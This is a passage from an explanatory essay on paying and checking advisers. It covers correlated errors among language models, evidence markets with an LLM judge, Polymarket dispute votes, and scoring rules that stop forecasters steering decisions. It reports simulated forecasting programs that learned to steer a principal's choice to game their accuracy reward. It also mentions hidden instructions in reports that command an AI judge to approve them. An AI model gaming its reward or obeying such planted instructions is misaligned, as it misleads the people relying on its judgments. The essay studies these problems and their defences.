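Advisers can give the same wrong answer without colluding, because they have learned from the same sources or use the same methods. Suppose every consultant uses a checklist that misses a fault in plan A. One adviser looks further, finds the fault, and knows that the peer's checklist will produce a "high" reading. In the first example, this adviser would score −0.4624 for reporting "low" and −0.1024 for reporting "high", so telling the firm about the fault would lower the adviser's score by 0.36.

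Miller and colleagues compare this problem with Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", who report what they think the boss will think. They recommend choosing questions so that advisers have no other information that would help them predict a peer's answers. A restaurant guide might ask separately about food, decor and service, but separate questions don't help if nobody thinks to ask about the hidden fault.

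Companies often use one language model to check another's work, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

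Adding more models to a panel may therefore help very little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models acting as judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. If that correlation stayed the same as more judges were added, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

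A majority label can be less accurate than one good adviser. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If a firm paid these models for agreeing with the majority, the best one would lose money on questions where it was right and the majority was wrong.

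Choosing models from different families seems a natural remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it made little difference. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a fraction p of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same one with probability

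p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two advisers each approve 30 per cent of bad plans, with a correlation of 0.36, they both approve about 16.6 per cent of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 14.5 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each adviser's approval rate for bad plans to 25 per cent reduces it more, to 13 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues saw the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families and read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When they read the same activity another way, the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

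These studies used multiple-choice questions and other short tasks with known answers, so their figures may not apply to forecasts of whether a project will succeed. But they are still a good reason for a firm to measure how independent its advisers are before counting their agreement as evidence.

### Remedies for collusion and for shared error

To make collusion harder, the firm can keep its advisers apart and choose each one's peer at random after all the reports are in. Miller and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious patterns and sending an outside expert to check the product. Scoring across many plans removes the reward for giving every plan the same answer, and identity checks stop one adviser from posing as several. Choosing peers who have nothing else at stake also helps. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) rejects peer prediction as a way to verify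 evidence because the method's guarantees don't carry over cleanly when the people checking the evidence also trade on the result.

Most of these measures do nothing about shared error. If all the consultants use the same faulty checklist, choosing a different one as the peer doesn't help. Scoring across many plans even rewards the fault. Two advisers whose checklist always gives them the same reading, and gives "high" half the time, would earn $0.50 per comparison, the same as the advisers who conspired to judge plans by length. The firm couldn't distinguish the faulty checklist from the conspiracy using the reports alone.

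To reduce shared error, the firm needs advisers who use different evidence and methods, not just different brand names, and it should test them on past cases where it knows the answer. This doesn't prevent collusion, since two advisers with quite different training can still agree to say "high". An outside expert's inspection can expose both problems, as long as the expert doesn't use the same checklist as the advisers.

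The firm can sometimes detect shared error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that each accept both share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Models trained to answer consistently make mostly this kind of mistake, so the check may detect none of their shared errors, even if there are many.

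## Can a judged record of evidence settle the question?

The consultants with the faulty checklist could all call plan A sound because nobody asked them for their evidence. A firm can collect the test logs, incident reports and other documents behind each opinion, have a judge decide what they establish, and use that decision as the label. The firm can get this label before running either plan, and a good judge would give one log that reveals the hidden fault more weight than the opinions of a dozen advisers who missed it.

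### A market that pays for evidence

Hossain and colleagues designed an evidence market, where traders can submit forecasts, evidence or both, and the evidence can settle the bets. An ordinary prediction market produces a price without the reasons behind it, and someone must eventually observe the event to settle the bets. The paper's main example is choosing the best language model for a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The firm could use such a market to ask which migration plan is better. The evidence could be small test cases that engineers try under both plans, such as moving a single database.

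1. The organizer lists the possible answers and announces how many items of evidence, K, will close the market.
2. Traders arrive one at a time and see all the evidence so far. Each can add items, revise the forecast of which answer will win, or do both.
3. A judge admits or rejects each item. An admitted item counts for or against each answer, so both plans can pass the same test case.
4. Once K items are in, the organizer calculates θ, the share of items that support each answer.
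5. A lottery picks the winner. The chance that it picks a given answer is exp(θ/τ) for that answer, divided by the sum of exp(θ/τ) over all the answers. This formula is called softmax, and τ is its temperature. A low temperature makes the best-supported answer almost certain to win, while a high one brings the odds close to even.

The payments start from the logarithmic score. In an ordinary market, a trader who changes the forecast for the winning answer from q₀ to q earns β ln(q/q₀), where β is a number of dollars that sets the scale. In an evidence market, β falls as good evidence accumulates. If a trader's evidence lowers it from β₀ to β₀ − x, the trader earns

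(β₀ − x) ln q − β₀ ln q₀.

Taking the average over the answers, weighted by the trader's beliefs, gives an expected payment of

β₀ Σ q ln(q/q₀) − x Σ q ln q.

The first part rewards improvements to the forecast. The second part rewards evidence and is never negative. It equals x times the entropy of the trader's belief, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the answers seem equally likely.

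Suppose the market forecast gives each of two plans a 50 per cent chance, β is $100, and a trader's test cases lower it to $97.50. A trader who leaves the forecast alone earns $2.50 × ln 2, or $1.73, whichever plan wins, so people who don't want to bet can still sell evidence. If the forecast gave one plan a 95 per cent chance, the same reduction in β would earn only about $0.50 on average, so a trader with evidence against that plan would have to make most of their money by changing the forecast. The organizer of a market with two answers can lose at most $100 × ln 2, or about $69.

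### What a trader can gain by hiding evidence

A trader's evidence helps to decide the lottery on which that trader is betting, so a trader may prefer to keep some of it back. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. A trader who holds M items and hides some of them can change their own belief about which answer will win by at most

M/(τK),

adding up the changes in probability over all the answers. With two answers, the chance of each can change by at most half that amount.

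Suppose K is 1,000 and a trader holds 50 items. If everyone submitted everything, 80 per cent of the items would support plan A and 60 per cent would support plan B. In all 50 of the trader's items, B passes the test and A fails it. If the trader hides them, the market waits for 50 more items from other people. Of the items other people hold, 84.2 per cent support A and 57.9 per cent support B. The last two rows of the table assume that the trader arrives when the forecast is even, knows what the others will submit, and would lower β from $100 to $97.50 by submitting all 50 items.

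| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins if the trader submits everything | 55% | 88% |
| Limit on the total change from hiding evidence | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance that A wins if the trader hides all 50 items | 57% | 93% |
| Expected pay for submitting everything | $2.22 | $33.70 |
| Expected pay for hiding all 50 items | $0.86 | $44.70 |

At the lower temperature, the trader does better by hiding the evidence for B and betting on A, because the result is then easier to predict. At the higher temperature, hiding the evidence hardly changes the lottery, so the trader would rather reveal it and be paid for it. The organizer then gets honest evidence, but the lottery picks the worse plan 45 per cent of the time. Even if every item supported A and none supported B, A would win only 73 per cent of the time at τ = 1.

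Hossain and colleagues reply that the organizer doesn't have to follow the lottery, whose purpose is to set the payments. If traders submit all their evidence, the organizer can see that A has 80 per cent support and B has 60, and can choose A. This is a good answer for a firm that wants the evidence, but it makes the price much less useful. At τ = 1, a price of 55 cents for A is a forecast of a nearly even lottery and gives little idea of how much better A is.

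The proof that traders profit by submitting all their evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. It shows that nobody can gain more than ε by hiding evidence, and that the organizer can make ε as small as they like by setting a high enough temperature. With these numbers and a temperature of 1, the proof allows a gain of up to about $35, far more than the trader could expect to earn. Hiding evidence is unprofitable in this example, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

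A complete record can still mislead the firm, because the market gives every admitted item the same weight. A log showing that plan A destroys customer accounts counts no more than a test in which plan B fails to copy the office phone list. For cases settled by the evidence, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring an item's quality by dividing the number of answers it counts against by the number it supports. With two plans, a test that one passes and the other fails scores 1, and a test that both pass scores 0. This encourages traders to look for tests that distinguish the plans, but a trader who has bet on B will look for tests that B passes and A fails, so the record isn't a fair sample of the work either. The limit on withholding covers only evidence that traders already hold. The paper treats evidence as free to acquire and leaves the cost of gathering it as an open problem.

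### Why silence should give an adviser away

Economists have long asked whether people need to be paid to reveal evidence, and in 1981 Paul Milgrom showed that suspicion of anyone who stays quiet can be enough. Suppose an adviser who wants the firm to choose plan B has tested it and got a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The adviser can show the result or keep quiet, but can't forge it.

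If the firm treats silence as an average score of 50, an adviser with any higher score will show it. Silence then means a score below 50, so the firm should estimate 25. An adviser with a score of 40 would now rather show it too, which lowers the estimate again. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until the firm treats silence as the worst possible score and every adviser with a better score has a reason to show it.

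It depends on the firm knowing that the adviser has something to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news. If there is an even chance that the adviser never ran the test, the firm can't assume that silence means the worst score. In this example, it should treat silence as a score of about 41, and an adviser with any lower score will stay silent. Even if 90 per cent of advisers have run the test, those with scores below 24 can still hide them. The firm's estimate is right on average, but the firm can't tell a bad plan from an untested one. It could do so by making advisers register each test before running it, and then asking for all the results.

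Unraveling also requires the firm to be suspicious enough of what it isn't told, and people often aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game where senders held private information and receivers had to act on it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Their decisions to withhold closely matched how they expected receivers to respond, and they were right on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback, which a firm making one big migration won't get.

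Rival advisers can protect even a firm that doesn't read silence as a sign of bad news. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between interested parties can bring out all the relevant facts if each fact is known to somebody who wants it revealed. The contractor for plan A will produce the bad test result that the contractor for plan B left out, but only if the contractor for A has access to it. Rivalry also fails when the advisers share an interest in hiding a fact. If both contractors know that the old machines could run safely for another five years, neither will mention it.

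An evidence market pays for relevant evidence whichever answer it supports, so it relies less on suspicion and rivalry. It does rely more on the judge, who has to make sure the evidence is real.

### Who checks the evidence?

Hiding 50 items out of 1,000 left plan A well ahead, but fabricated items can do more damage. Suppose genuine evidence supports A 80 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, and a trader gets fabricated items that all favor B admitted to the record. If 167 of the 1,000 items are fabricated, B comes out ahead, so the organizer can no longer ignore the lottery and read the right answer from the record.

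Other traders would make poor inspectors, according to Hossain and colleagues. A trader who has already bet on B wants to admit only evidence for B. A trader who plans to bet later wants to reject all evidence, because each admitted item lowers β and leaves less money to win. Paying inspectors enough to outweigh these interests could be very expensive. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model as the judge and letting traders challenge it.

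1. The model reads the item and the evidence already admitted. It rejects anything irrelevant, false or repetitive, and gives its reasons.
2. For a limited time, traders can bid for the right to dispute the decision by offering to stake money on it. The highest bidder wins, and the auction sets the stake at the second-highest bid.
3. The winner writes a counter-argument.
4. The model decides again after reading the item, its first decision and the counter-argument.
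5. If it changes its mind, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise the challenger loses the stake.

A challenger who stakes $100 for a reward of $20, and has nothing else to gain, needs to be more than 83 per cent sure of success. This discourages frivolous disputes, but also some good ones. Traders with bets have more to gain. One item can change A's chance of winning by at most 1/(2τK), so for a trader who will collect $10,000 if A wins, the item is worth at most $5 at τ = 1 and $50 at τ = 0.1. A high temperature therefore also protects the judge by making each decision less valuable to manipulate.

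The auction gives the right to argue to the person willing to risk the most money, who may not have the best argument. A rich trader could win the auction to argue badly and keep a better challenger out. Hossain and colleagues say the organizer must cap the stakes to stop wealthy traders from dominating disputes, and they acknowledge that the model remains a central point of failure. The same model also judges the challenge, so if it rejected an item because it handles databases poorly, it may well misjudge the counter-argument too.

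Language models also tend to favor their own writing. Della Penna cites 2024 research by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who linked this preference to the models' ability to recognize their own text. An adviser who knew which model was judging could use the same model to write the report. Judging with another company's model may help, although different companies' models still share many mistakes.

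Della Penna suggests processing each report before anyone judges it, a step he calls hardening. Someone extracts the factual claims, attaches the passages and sources that support them, and records the adviser's assumptions. People can still read the original, but its persuasive language doesn't automatically become official evidence. Hardening should also keep the judge from obeying instructions hidden in a report, such as a command for a model to approve it. But hardening may remove useful detail, so someone also needs to check the work of whoever does it.

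Even with an honest judge, the label in an evidence market is not external, because it depends partly on the scored trader's own evidence. One of Della Penna's suggestions is to leave each trader's evidence out of the record used to score that trader. For the trader with 50 items, the record would then show 84.2 per cent support for A and 57.9 per cent for B whether or not the trader submitted the items, unless other traders reacted, so hiding them would no longer affect the trader's own lottery. This can work with individual scores, but not in a market in tradable shares, where a share in plan A has to pay every holder the same amount.

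The judge's task is easier if the firm will eventually observe the outcome, because the evidence then affects only how much traders earn. For this case, Hossain and colleagues measure an item's quality by how far it moves the judge's own forecast. Irrelevant or repeated evidence shouldn't move the forecast, so it earns nothing. However, the formula adds up the size of each movement and ignores its direction. Suppose one document raises the judge's forecast for A from 0.5 to 0.9 and another brings it back to 0.5. A trader who submits them separately gets credit for two large movements, while one who submits them together gets no credit. Traders could exploit this by submitting one-sided evidence first and the evidence that offsets it later.

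### Arguing both sides before a weaker judge

A judge who knows less than the advisers may do better if two of them argue against each other. This applies Milgrom and Roberts's idea to a courtroom. Each side has a reason to point out the other's omissions, and the judge only has to decide which side has answered the objections.

Khan and colleagues tested this with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but they could see quotations from it that the experimenters' software had checked. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without any help. Human judges did so 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help.

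The checked quotations gave the judges some solid evidence, which may explain part of the improvement. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked better than hearing from a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, so their percentages are a poor guide to how well a current judge would do with current debaters.

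The firm's case is closer to the favorable one, since the contractors have logs that the board hasn't seen. The board could ask each contractor to attack the other's evidence, and let them quote only from logs that an engineer has verified. In the dispute procedure of Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, the challenger argues only against the judge's earlier reasons, and nobody is assigned to defend the original decision.

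### A vote on a deal that hadn't happened yet

Polymarket already uses a crowd of voters to settle disputes over real money. It relies on UMA, a system that reports real-world events to programs on a blockchain. Anyone who holds UMA's tokens can stake them and vote, and a larger stake carries more votes.

Most markets never reach a vote. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the challenge period lasts two hours to two days. If someone disputes the answer, token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes another two to four days, and those who voted for the wrong answer lose some of their stake. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed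 answers on Polymarket, or about 1 per cent.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "yes" implied a 9 per cent chance on March 24 and 100 per cent a day later, although there had been no official agreement. Proposing an answer required a bond of only $750. Someone proposed "yes", someone else challenged it, and the token holders ruled for "yes". Many users suspected that one large holder had swung the vote. Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected, but said it was not a market failure of the kind that justifies refunds.

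*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that public evidence can't guarantee a correct settlement. Anyone could check that there was no deal yet, but the winning vote determined the official answer, and nobody had the authority to overrule it. The penalty for wrong votes makes this worse, because if a group with enough tokens votes for a false answer, the people who voted for the true one lose part of their stake.

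A voter who fears this will try to guess how the largest token holders will vote, much like an adviser paid for agreeing with the majority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, reports that the five largest UMA accounts controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes and the top 13 controlled more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a ruling. According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, Bloomberg found that nine accounts had cast about half of the tokens in Polymarket votes over three years, and had almost always voted together and won. Voting together doesn't prove manipulation, since careful voters who all reached the correct answer would do the same.

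The voters may also have money on the result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some token holders had bet on the markets whose disputes they were deciding. Hossain and colleagues rejected traders as inspectors because traders have this kind of stake in the result.

In other disputes, the facts are clear but the question is ambiguous. Another market asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders argued over whether this was a suit. They proposed and disputed both answers before the vote ended in "no", according to Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit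 Market Resolves* put the trading volume at $242 million and the value of all UMA tokens at $95 million. These figures somewhat exaggerate the temptation to manipulate the vote, because volume counts every trade and an attacker could win only a fraction of it. In June 2026, a $345 million market was in dispute over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities, according to Dina (2026) in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

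Most disputes are more routine. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54 per cent ended in a ruling that the proposed answer had come too early. Wen and colleagues also gave language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and asked which would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Careful wording may therefore prevent fewer disputes than the suit market suggests.

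A language model could perhaps replace the voters. Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 disputed markets, using web searches limited to information from before the ruling. The best model agreed with UMA's ruling in 89.6 per cent of cases and the worst in 71.4 per cent. But these figures measure agreement with the token holders, who are sometimes wrong. A model that had correctly rejected "yes" in the mineral-deal market would have been marked wrong. The experiment also relied on the models to follow the time limit, and a later news report could have revealed the ruling.

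Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but allow an appeal. Anyone who thinks a ruling is wrong could put up a bond and take it to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of those who voted for it and use the money to compensate traders. Before each vote, the system would check that voters had staked enough money. If a false ruling would be worth $2 million and an attacker needs 65 per cent of the votes, voters must stake at least $2 million/0.65, or about $3.1 million, so that the attackers would lose at least as much as they could gain.

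Voters also need a reason to study the evidence. In simulations based on Polymarket and UMA records, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99 per cent of the markets the system accepted, assuming moderate checking costs. When checking was expensive, the figure stayed below $500. The scheme depends on the reviewer being independent and correct, though the reviewer would hear only appeals.

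## Does scoring advisers against one another stop them steering the decision?

A firm without a judge or auditor it trusts, and that won't run the worse plan by lottery, can hire two advisers and pay each for forecasting better than the other. Under Hudson's proposed joint score, both advisers forecast both plans and the firm runs one. Each adviser then gets a proper score for their forecast of that plan, minus the other adviser's score. With three or more advisers, each gets their own score minus the average of the others'. The label is the observed outcome of the plan the firm ran, so the forecasts for the other plan still go untested.

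### Why a predictable plan no longer pays

A lone adviser who forecasts q for a plan with a true chance p expects a Brier score of −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The p(1 − p) part is what gave the adviser a reason to talk the firm into plan B. If a rival forecasts r for the same plan, subtracting the rival's expected score from the adviser's leaves

(r − p)² − (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) term cancels out. A more predictable plan would raise both advisers' scores by the same amount, so neither would get ahead. Each adviser can't change the rival's forecast, and does best by reducing their own error to zero.

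The firm also needs a rule for when advisers disagree. In Hudson's main version, the firm believes the more favorable forecast for each plan, then runs the plan with the best forecast. Suppose one adviser honestly reports 0.5 for plan A and 0.25 for plan B. With the logarithmic score, the other adviser can expect the following.

| The other adviser's reports for A and B | Plan the firm runs | That adviser's expected joint score |
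|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | A | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | A | −0.223 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | B | −0.141 |

A lone adviser gained 0.131 by understating A. When two advisers are scored against each other and only one understates A, the firm still runs A because the rival reports 0.5 for it, and the adviser who lied loses 0.223 to the rival. If both reported 0.2 for A, the firm would run B and both would score zero, but either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth about A.

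Hudson's proof that this works in general has three steps, which are easiest to follow with two advisers:

1. In equilibrium, both advisers expect a score of zero. Either could copy the other's forecasts and get exactly zero, so neither expects less, and the two scores always add up to zero, so neither expects more.
2. Nobody makes a plan look better than A really is. If someone did, the firm would run such a plan, and the other adviser could forecast it honestly without changing the decision. That adviser would expect more than zero, which contradicts the first step.
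3. Nobody understates A. If someone did, the other adviser could report A's true chance, get A chosen and again expect more than zero.

The firm therefore runs A, and both advisers forecast it honestly. This makes the combination of score and decision rule quasi-strictly proper. Othman and Sandholm had shown that no symmetric score can meet this standard with a single adviser. With several advisers, Hudson requires the standard to hold in every equilibrium. As before, advisers gain nothing by lying about the other actions.

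Advisers may have nothing to lose either, within limits. Suppose an adviser reports 0.05 for B. The rival could report just over 0.5 for B, get the firm to run B, and still be less wrong than the first adviser. With the logarithmic score, this threat rules out forecasts for B below about 0.08. With the Brier score, even a forecast of 0 for B can be part of an equilibrium.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can be quasi-strictly proper only if it is zero-sum, apart from a constant that everyone receives. So rewarding each adviser separately for accuracy won't produce the same honesty.

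A firm that can measure the value of the result can use two advisers more simply, by paying one a share of the result for recommending a plan and the other a proper score for forecasting how that plan will turn out. This works even if the two know different things. The joint score is more useful to a principal who can say which of two forecasts is preferable but can't put a value on every possible result in advance.

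### Whose forecast should the firm believe?

Hudson accepts that a principal may find it hard to commit to believing the more favorable forecast, since that means ignoring half the advice. The principal can average the forecasts instead. With two advisers, averaging is also quasi-strictly proper for any principal who ranks uncertain prospects consistently, including anyone who maximizes expected value.

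With more advisers, averaging their forecasts can leave the firm in a bad equilibrium. Suppose six advisers all report 0 for A and 0.25 for B. If one of them switches to 1 for A and 0 for B, the average for A rises only to 0.17, while the average for B is still 0.21. No adviser can get A chosen alone, so under the Brier score none has a reason to change its report. Hudson shows that the problem disappears if advisers can change their reports together, or if the firm sometimes leaves some of them out of the average at random. The firm could also follow the forecasts of one adviser picked at random, since in equilibrium every adviser's forecasts would lead to A.

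The choice of rule matters more if an adviser has a stake in the decision. Suppose the firm pays $1,000 per point, one adviser honestly reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, and the other wants B to win. If the firm believes the more favorable forecast, the biased adviser has to report more than 0.5 for B, which costs him $141 on average. If the firm averages the forecasts, he can report 0.26 for B and 0 for A, which the firm won't test. The averages are then 0.255 for B and 0.25 for A, so the firm runs B, and the lie costs him about 26 cents on average.

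Believing the favorable forecast is also risky. If just one adviser insists that plan C is almost sure to work, the firm has promised to run it, even though that plan wipes the old machines before copying the data. If it failed, the adviser would lose some money and the firm would lose $100 million. In theory the penalty deters advisers from lying about the plan, but it doesn't deter an adviser who is mistaken.

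### Adding a small lottery

A firm that also wants honest forecasts for plan B can run B occasionally. Chen and colleagues required every plan to have some chance of being chosen. Hudson shows that with a joint score, the firm can limit the lottery to plans it would be willing to run if it knew the truth and still get honest forecasts for all of them, so it can leave out plan C.

The firm also doesn't have to divide the score by the odds. That division stopped a lone adviser from profiting by changing the odds, but honest rivals expect to score zero on every plan in the lottery, so changing the odds gains them nothing. The firm avoids the enormous payments and doesn't need to know exactly how likely it was to choose each plan. But advisers have only a weak incentive to report honestly. If the firm runs B 1 per cent of the time, an adviser who reports 0.1 for B instead of 0.25 expects to lose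 only 0.0009 points.

### Simulated advisers

Hudson tested the joint score on small forecasting programs. Each round had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal with random preferences chose an action, usually one that looked good. The training method accounted for how each forecast changed the principal's choice, so the programs could learn to steer it.

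Programs rewarded for plain accuracy learned to steer the decision. They became the most accurate about whichever action the principal chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The principal's results stopped improving early. With the joint score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the principal's results kept improving.

In another test, Hudson started with programs that had already learned to steer. Training each program against an identical copy of itself reduced steering about as well as removing the reward for it. Training two slightly different versions of a program against each other reduced steering faster and more completely, perhaps because the principal then tried a wider range of actions.

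These results held when Hudson changed the scoring formula and the way the principal combined forecasts. But the simulated principal chose partly at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well the joint score works for a firm that always runs the better-looking plan. Hudson also describes the environment as a toy and calls for tests with real data.

### Advisers who know different things

The main theorem assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Copies of one program nearly meet this assumption, but two consultants usually don't.

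Suppose a careful adviser knows that the true chances are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, while a careless rival guesses 0.4 and 0.45. If the careful adviser is honest, the firm runs A and the adviser expects to beat the rival by (0.4 − 0.5)², or 0.01, under the Brier score. If the adviser instead reports 0.2 for A, the firm runs B and the expected margin rises to (0.45 − 0.25)², or 0.04. The adviser again gains by steering the decision, this time toward the plan where the rival's forecast is least accurate.

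An adviser may also profit from a rival's mistake without lying. Suppose the checklist from the earlier example, which missed a fault in plan A, leads one adviser to report 0.8 for A, while another finds the fault and honestly reports 0.2. Both give B a 0.25 chance. The joint score uses the actual outcome as its label, so it rewards the warning by 0.36 on average, whereas scoring against a peer's report would have penalized it. But a firm that believes the favorable forecast runs A anyway. The adviser who found the fault has no reason to tell the rival, who would then correct the forecast and remove the 0.36 advantage.

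The firm can reduce both problems by giving the advisers the same logs and letting them question each other before they forecast. It would then depend more on those logs, because advisers who share a mistake make the same forecast and score zero, however badly the plan turns out. Hudson leaves the case where advisers have different information to future work.

### Copying, and the question of pay

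The order in which advisers report also matters. An adviser who sees the rival's forecasts before reporting can copy them and score exactly zero, the same score an honest adviser expects, while avoiding the work of inspecting the plans. If the rival expects to be copied, nothing they report will affect their own score, so they have no reason to inspect the plans either. The firm should collect the forecasts sealed, or at least make sure whoever reports last already knows enough to correct a mistake.

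Even when forecasts are sealed, two honest advisers with the same information are both paid nothing, whatever happens. If inspecting the plans costs each of them $500, each loses $500 by taking the job.

Hudson's formula lets the firm add a constant to everybody's score. A fee of $500 or more would cover the inspection, and it wouldn't encourage lying because it doesn't depend on the forecasts, the chosen plan or the result. A fee paid only when A is complete would give both advisers a reason to promote A. A constant doesn't encourage careful work, though. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that advisers who receive only a fixed payment have no reason to gather information if doing so takes effort or money.

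The joint score can give advisers that reason if the stakes are high enough. Suppose an adviser skips the inspection and forecasts 0.5 for a plan whose chance is really 0.8. They would expect to lose 0.09 points to a rival who inspected the plan, so the firm must pay more than about $5,600 per point to make a $500 inspection worthwhile. Unlike peer prediction, the joint score at these stakes also discourages both advisers from giving empty answers, because either could inspect the plan and expect to win 0.09 points.

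One of Hudson's extensions searches a long list of plans. The firm splits the list in half, asks what would happen if it continued the search in each half, keeps the better half and repeats. It can find the best of 1,000 plans in about ten comparisons. The proof requires the constant in the score to be zero, but the firm could still pay one flat fee for the whole job.

### Two against one

When the firm scores forecasters separately, those who disagree can guarantee themselves a profit by coordinating. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which three people put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Each earns $1 minus the squared error of their forecast. If they report honestly, they earn $1.84 in total if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If they all report the average, 0.4, they earn $1.92 or $2.52, which is 8 cents more either way. They can split the extra money without knowing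 anything more about the weather.

Researchers call this arbitrage. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that zero-sum scores also allow it, for any coalition of two or more advisers that leaves someone out. Suppose one of three advisers believes A has a 0.2 chance of success and another believes 0.8. If the firm runs A and pays Hudson's joint score at $1,000 per Brier point, these two can gain $90 between them by both reporting 0.5 instead of their true beliefs. The third adviser loses $90 as a result, whether A succeeds or fails.

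The profit comes from outsiders, so it is largest when the coalition holds half the money at stake. It also gives outsiders less reason to take part. Members needn't know they belong to a coalition. A website could collect people's forecasts, pay each person what their forecast would have earned if entered separately, submit the average on everyone's behalf and keep the difference.

The firm then sees agreement where there was none and can't tell which adviser is more accurate. This is harmless if the firm only wanted a weighted average and uses the Brier score, because the coalition reports that average. But it does harm a firm that follows the most favorable forecast, because the firm no longer sees the 0.8 forecast.

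Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues found one that does, as long as no forecast is too close to 0 or 1. But with five advisers and forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9, its payments can reach about 10 trillion times the basic unit. Scaling them down leaves advisers with almost no incentive when the average forecast is near 0.5.

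Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, then found a rule without that restriction. With m advisers, each receives

own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average forecast) + α × (the others' average forecast for what actually happened).

The first two terms make a coalition's total pay depend only on its members' average forecast. The last term ensures that any change in that average costs the coalition money under at least one outcome. A coalition may still be able to raise its expected pay by taking that risk. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents rules that also prevent this.

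These rules are for events that the forecasts don't influence, and Neyman and Roughgarden's rule could give advisers a reason to steer the decision again. For a plan that can only succeed or fail, their proof requires α to be negative or, with three advisers, at least 16. If three advisers share the same information and report honestly, each expects a score of (α − 3)(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the plan's chance of success, so the score depends on how predictable the outcome is. With α at 16, each expects 6.5 if the firm runs A and 8.1 if it runs B, so all three would prefer the worse plan.

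A firm with two advisers doesn't face this conflict. The simple difference between their scores removes the reward for steering and prevents arbitrage, because the total is always zero. But a zero total also means that if the contractor for plan B bribes both advisers to falsely report 0.2 for A, the firm runs B and neither adviser loses anything. At $1,000 per point, either could earn $223 on average by breaking the deal while the other keeps it, so the contractor must offer each more than that or find a way to enforce it.

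### Steering by leaving things out

An adviser can also steer a decision through what it leaves out of the forecast. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) considers a firm deciding whether to replace its software.

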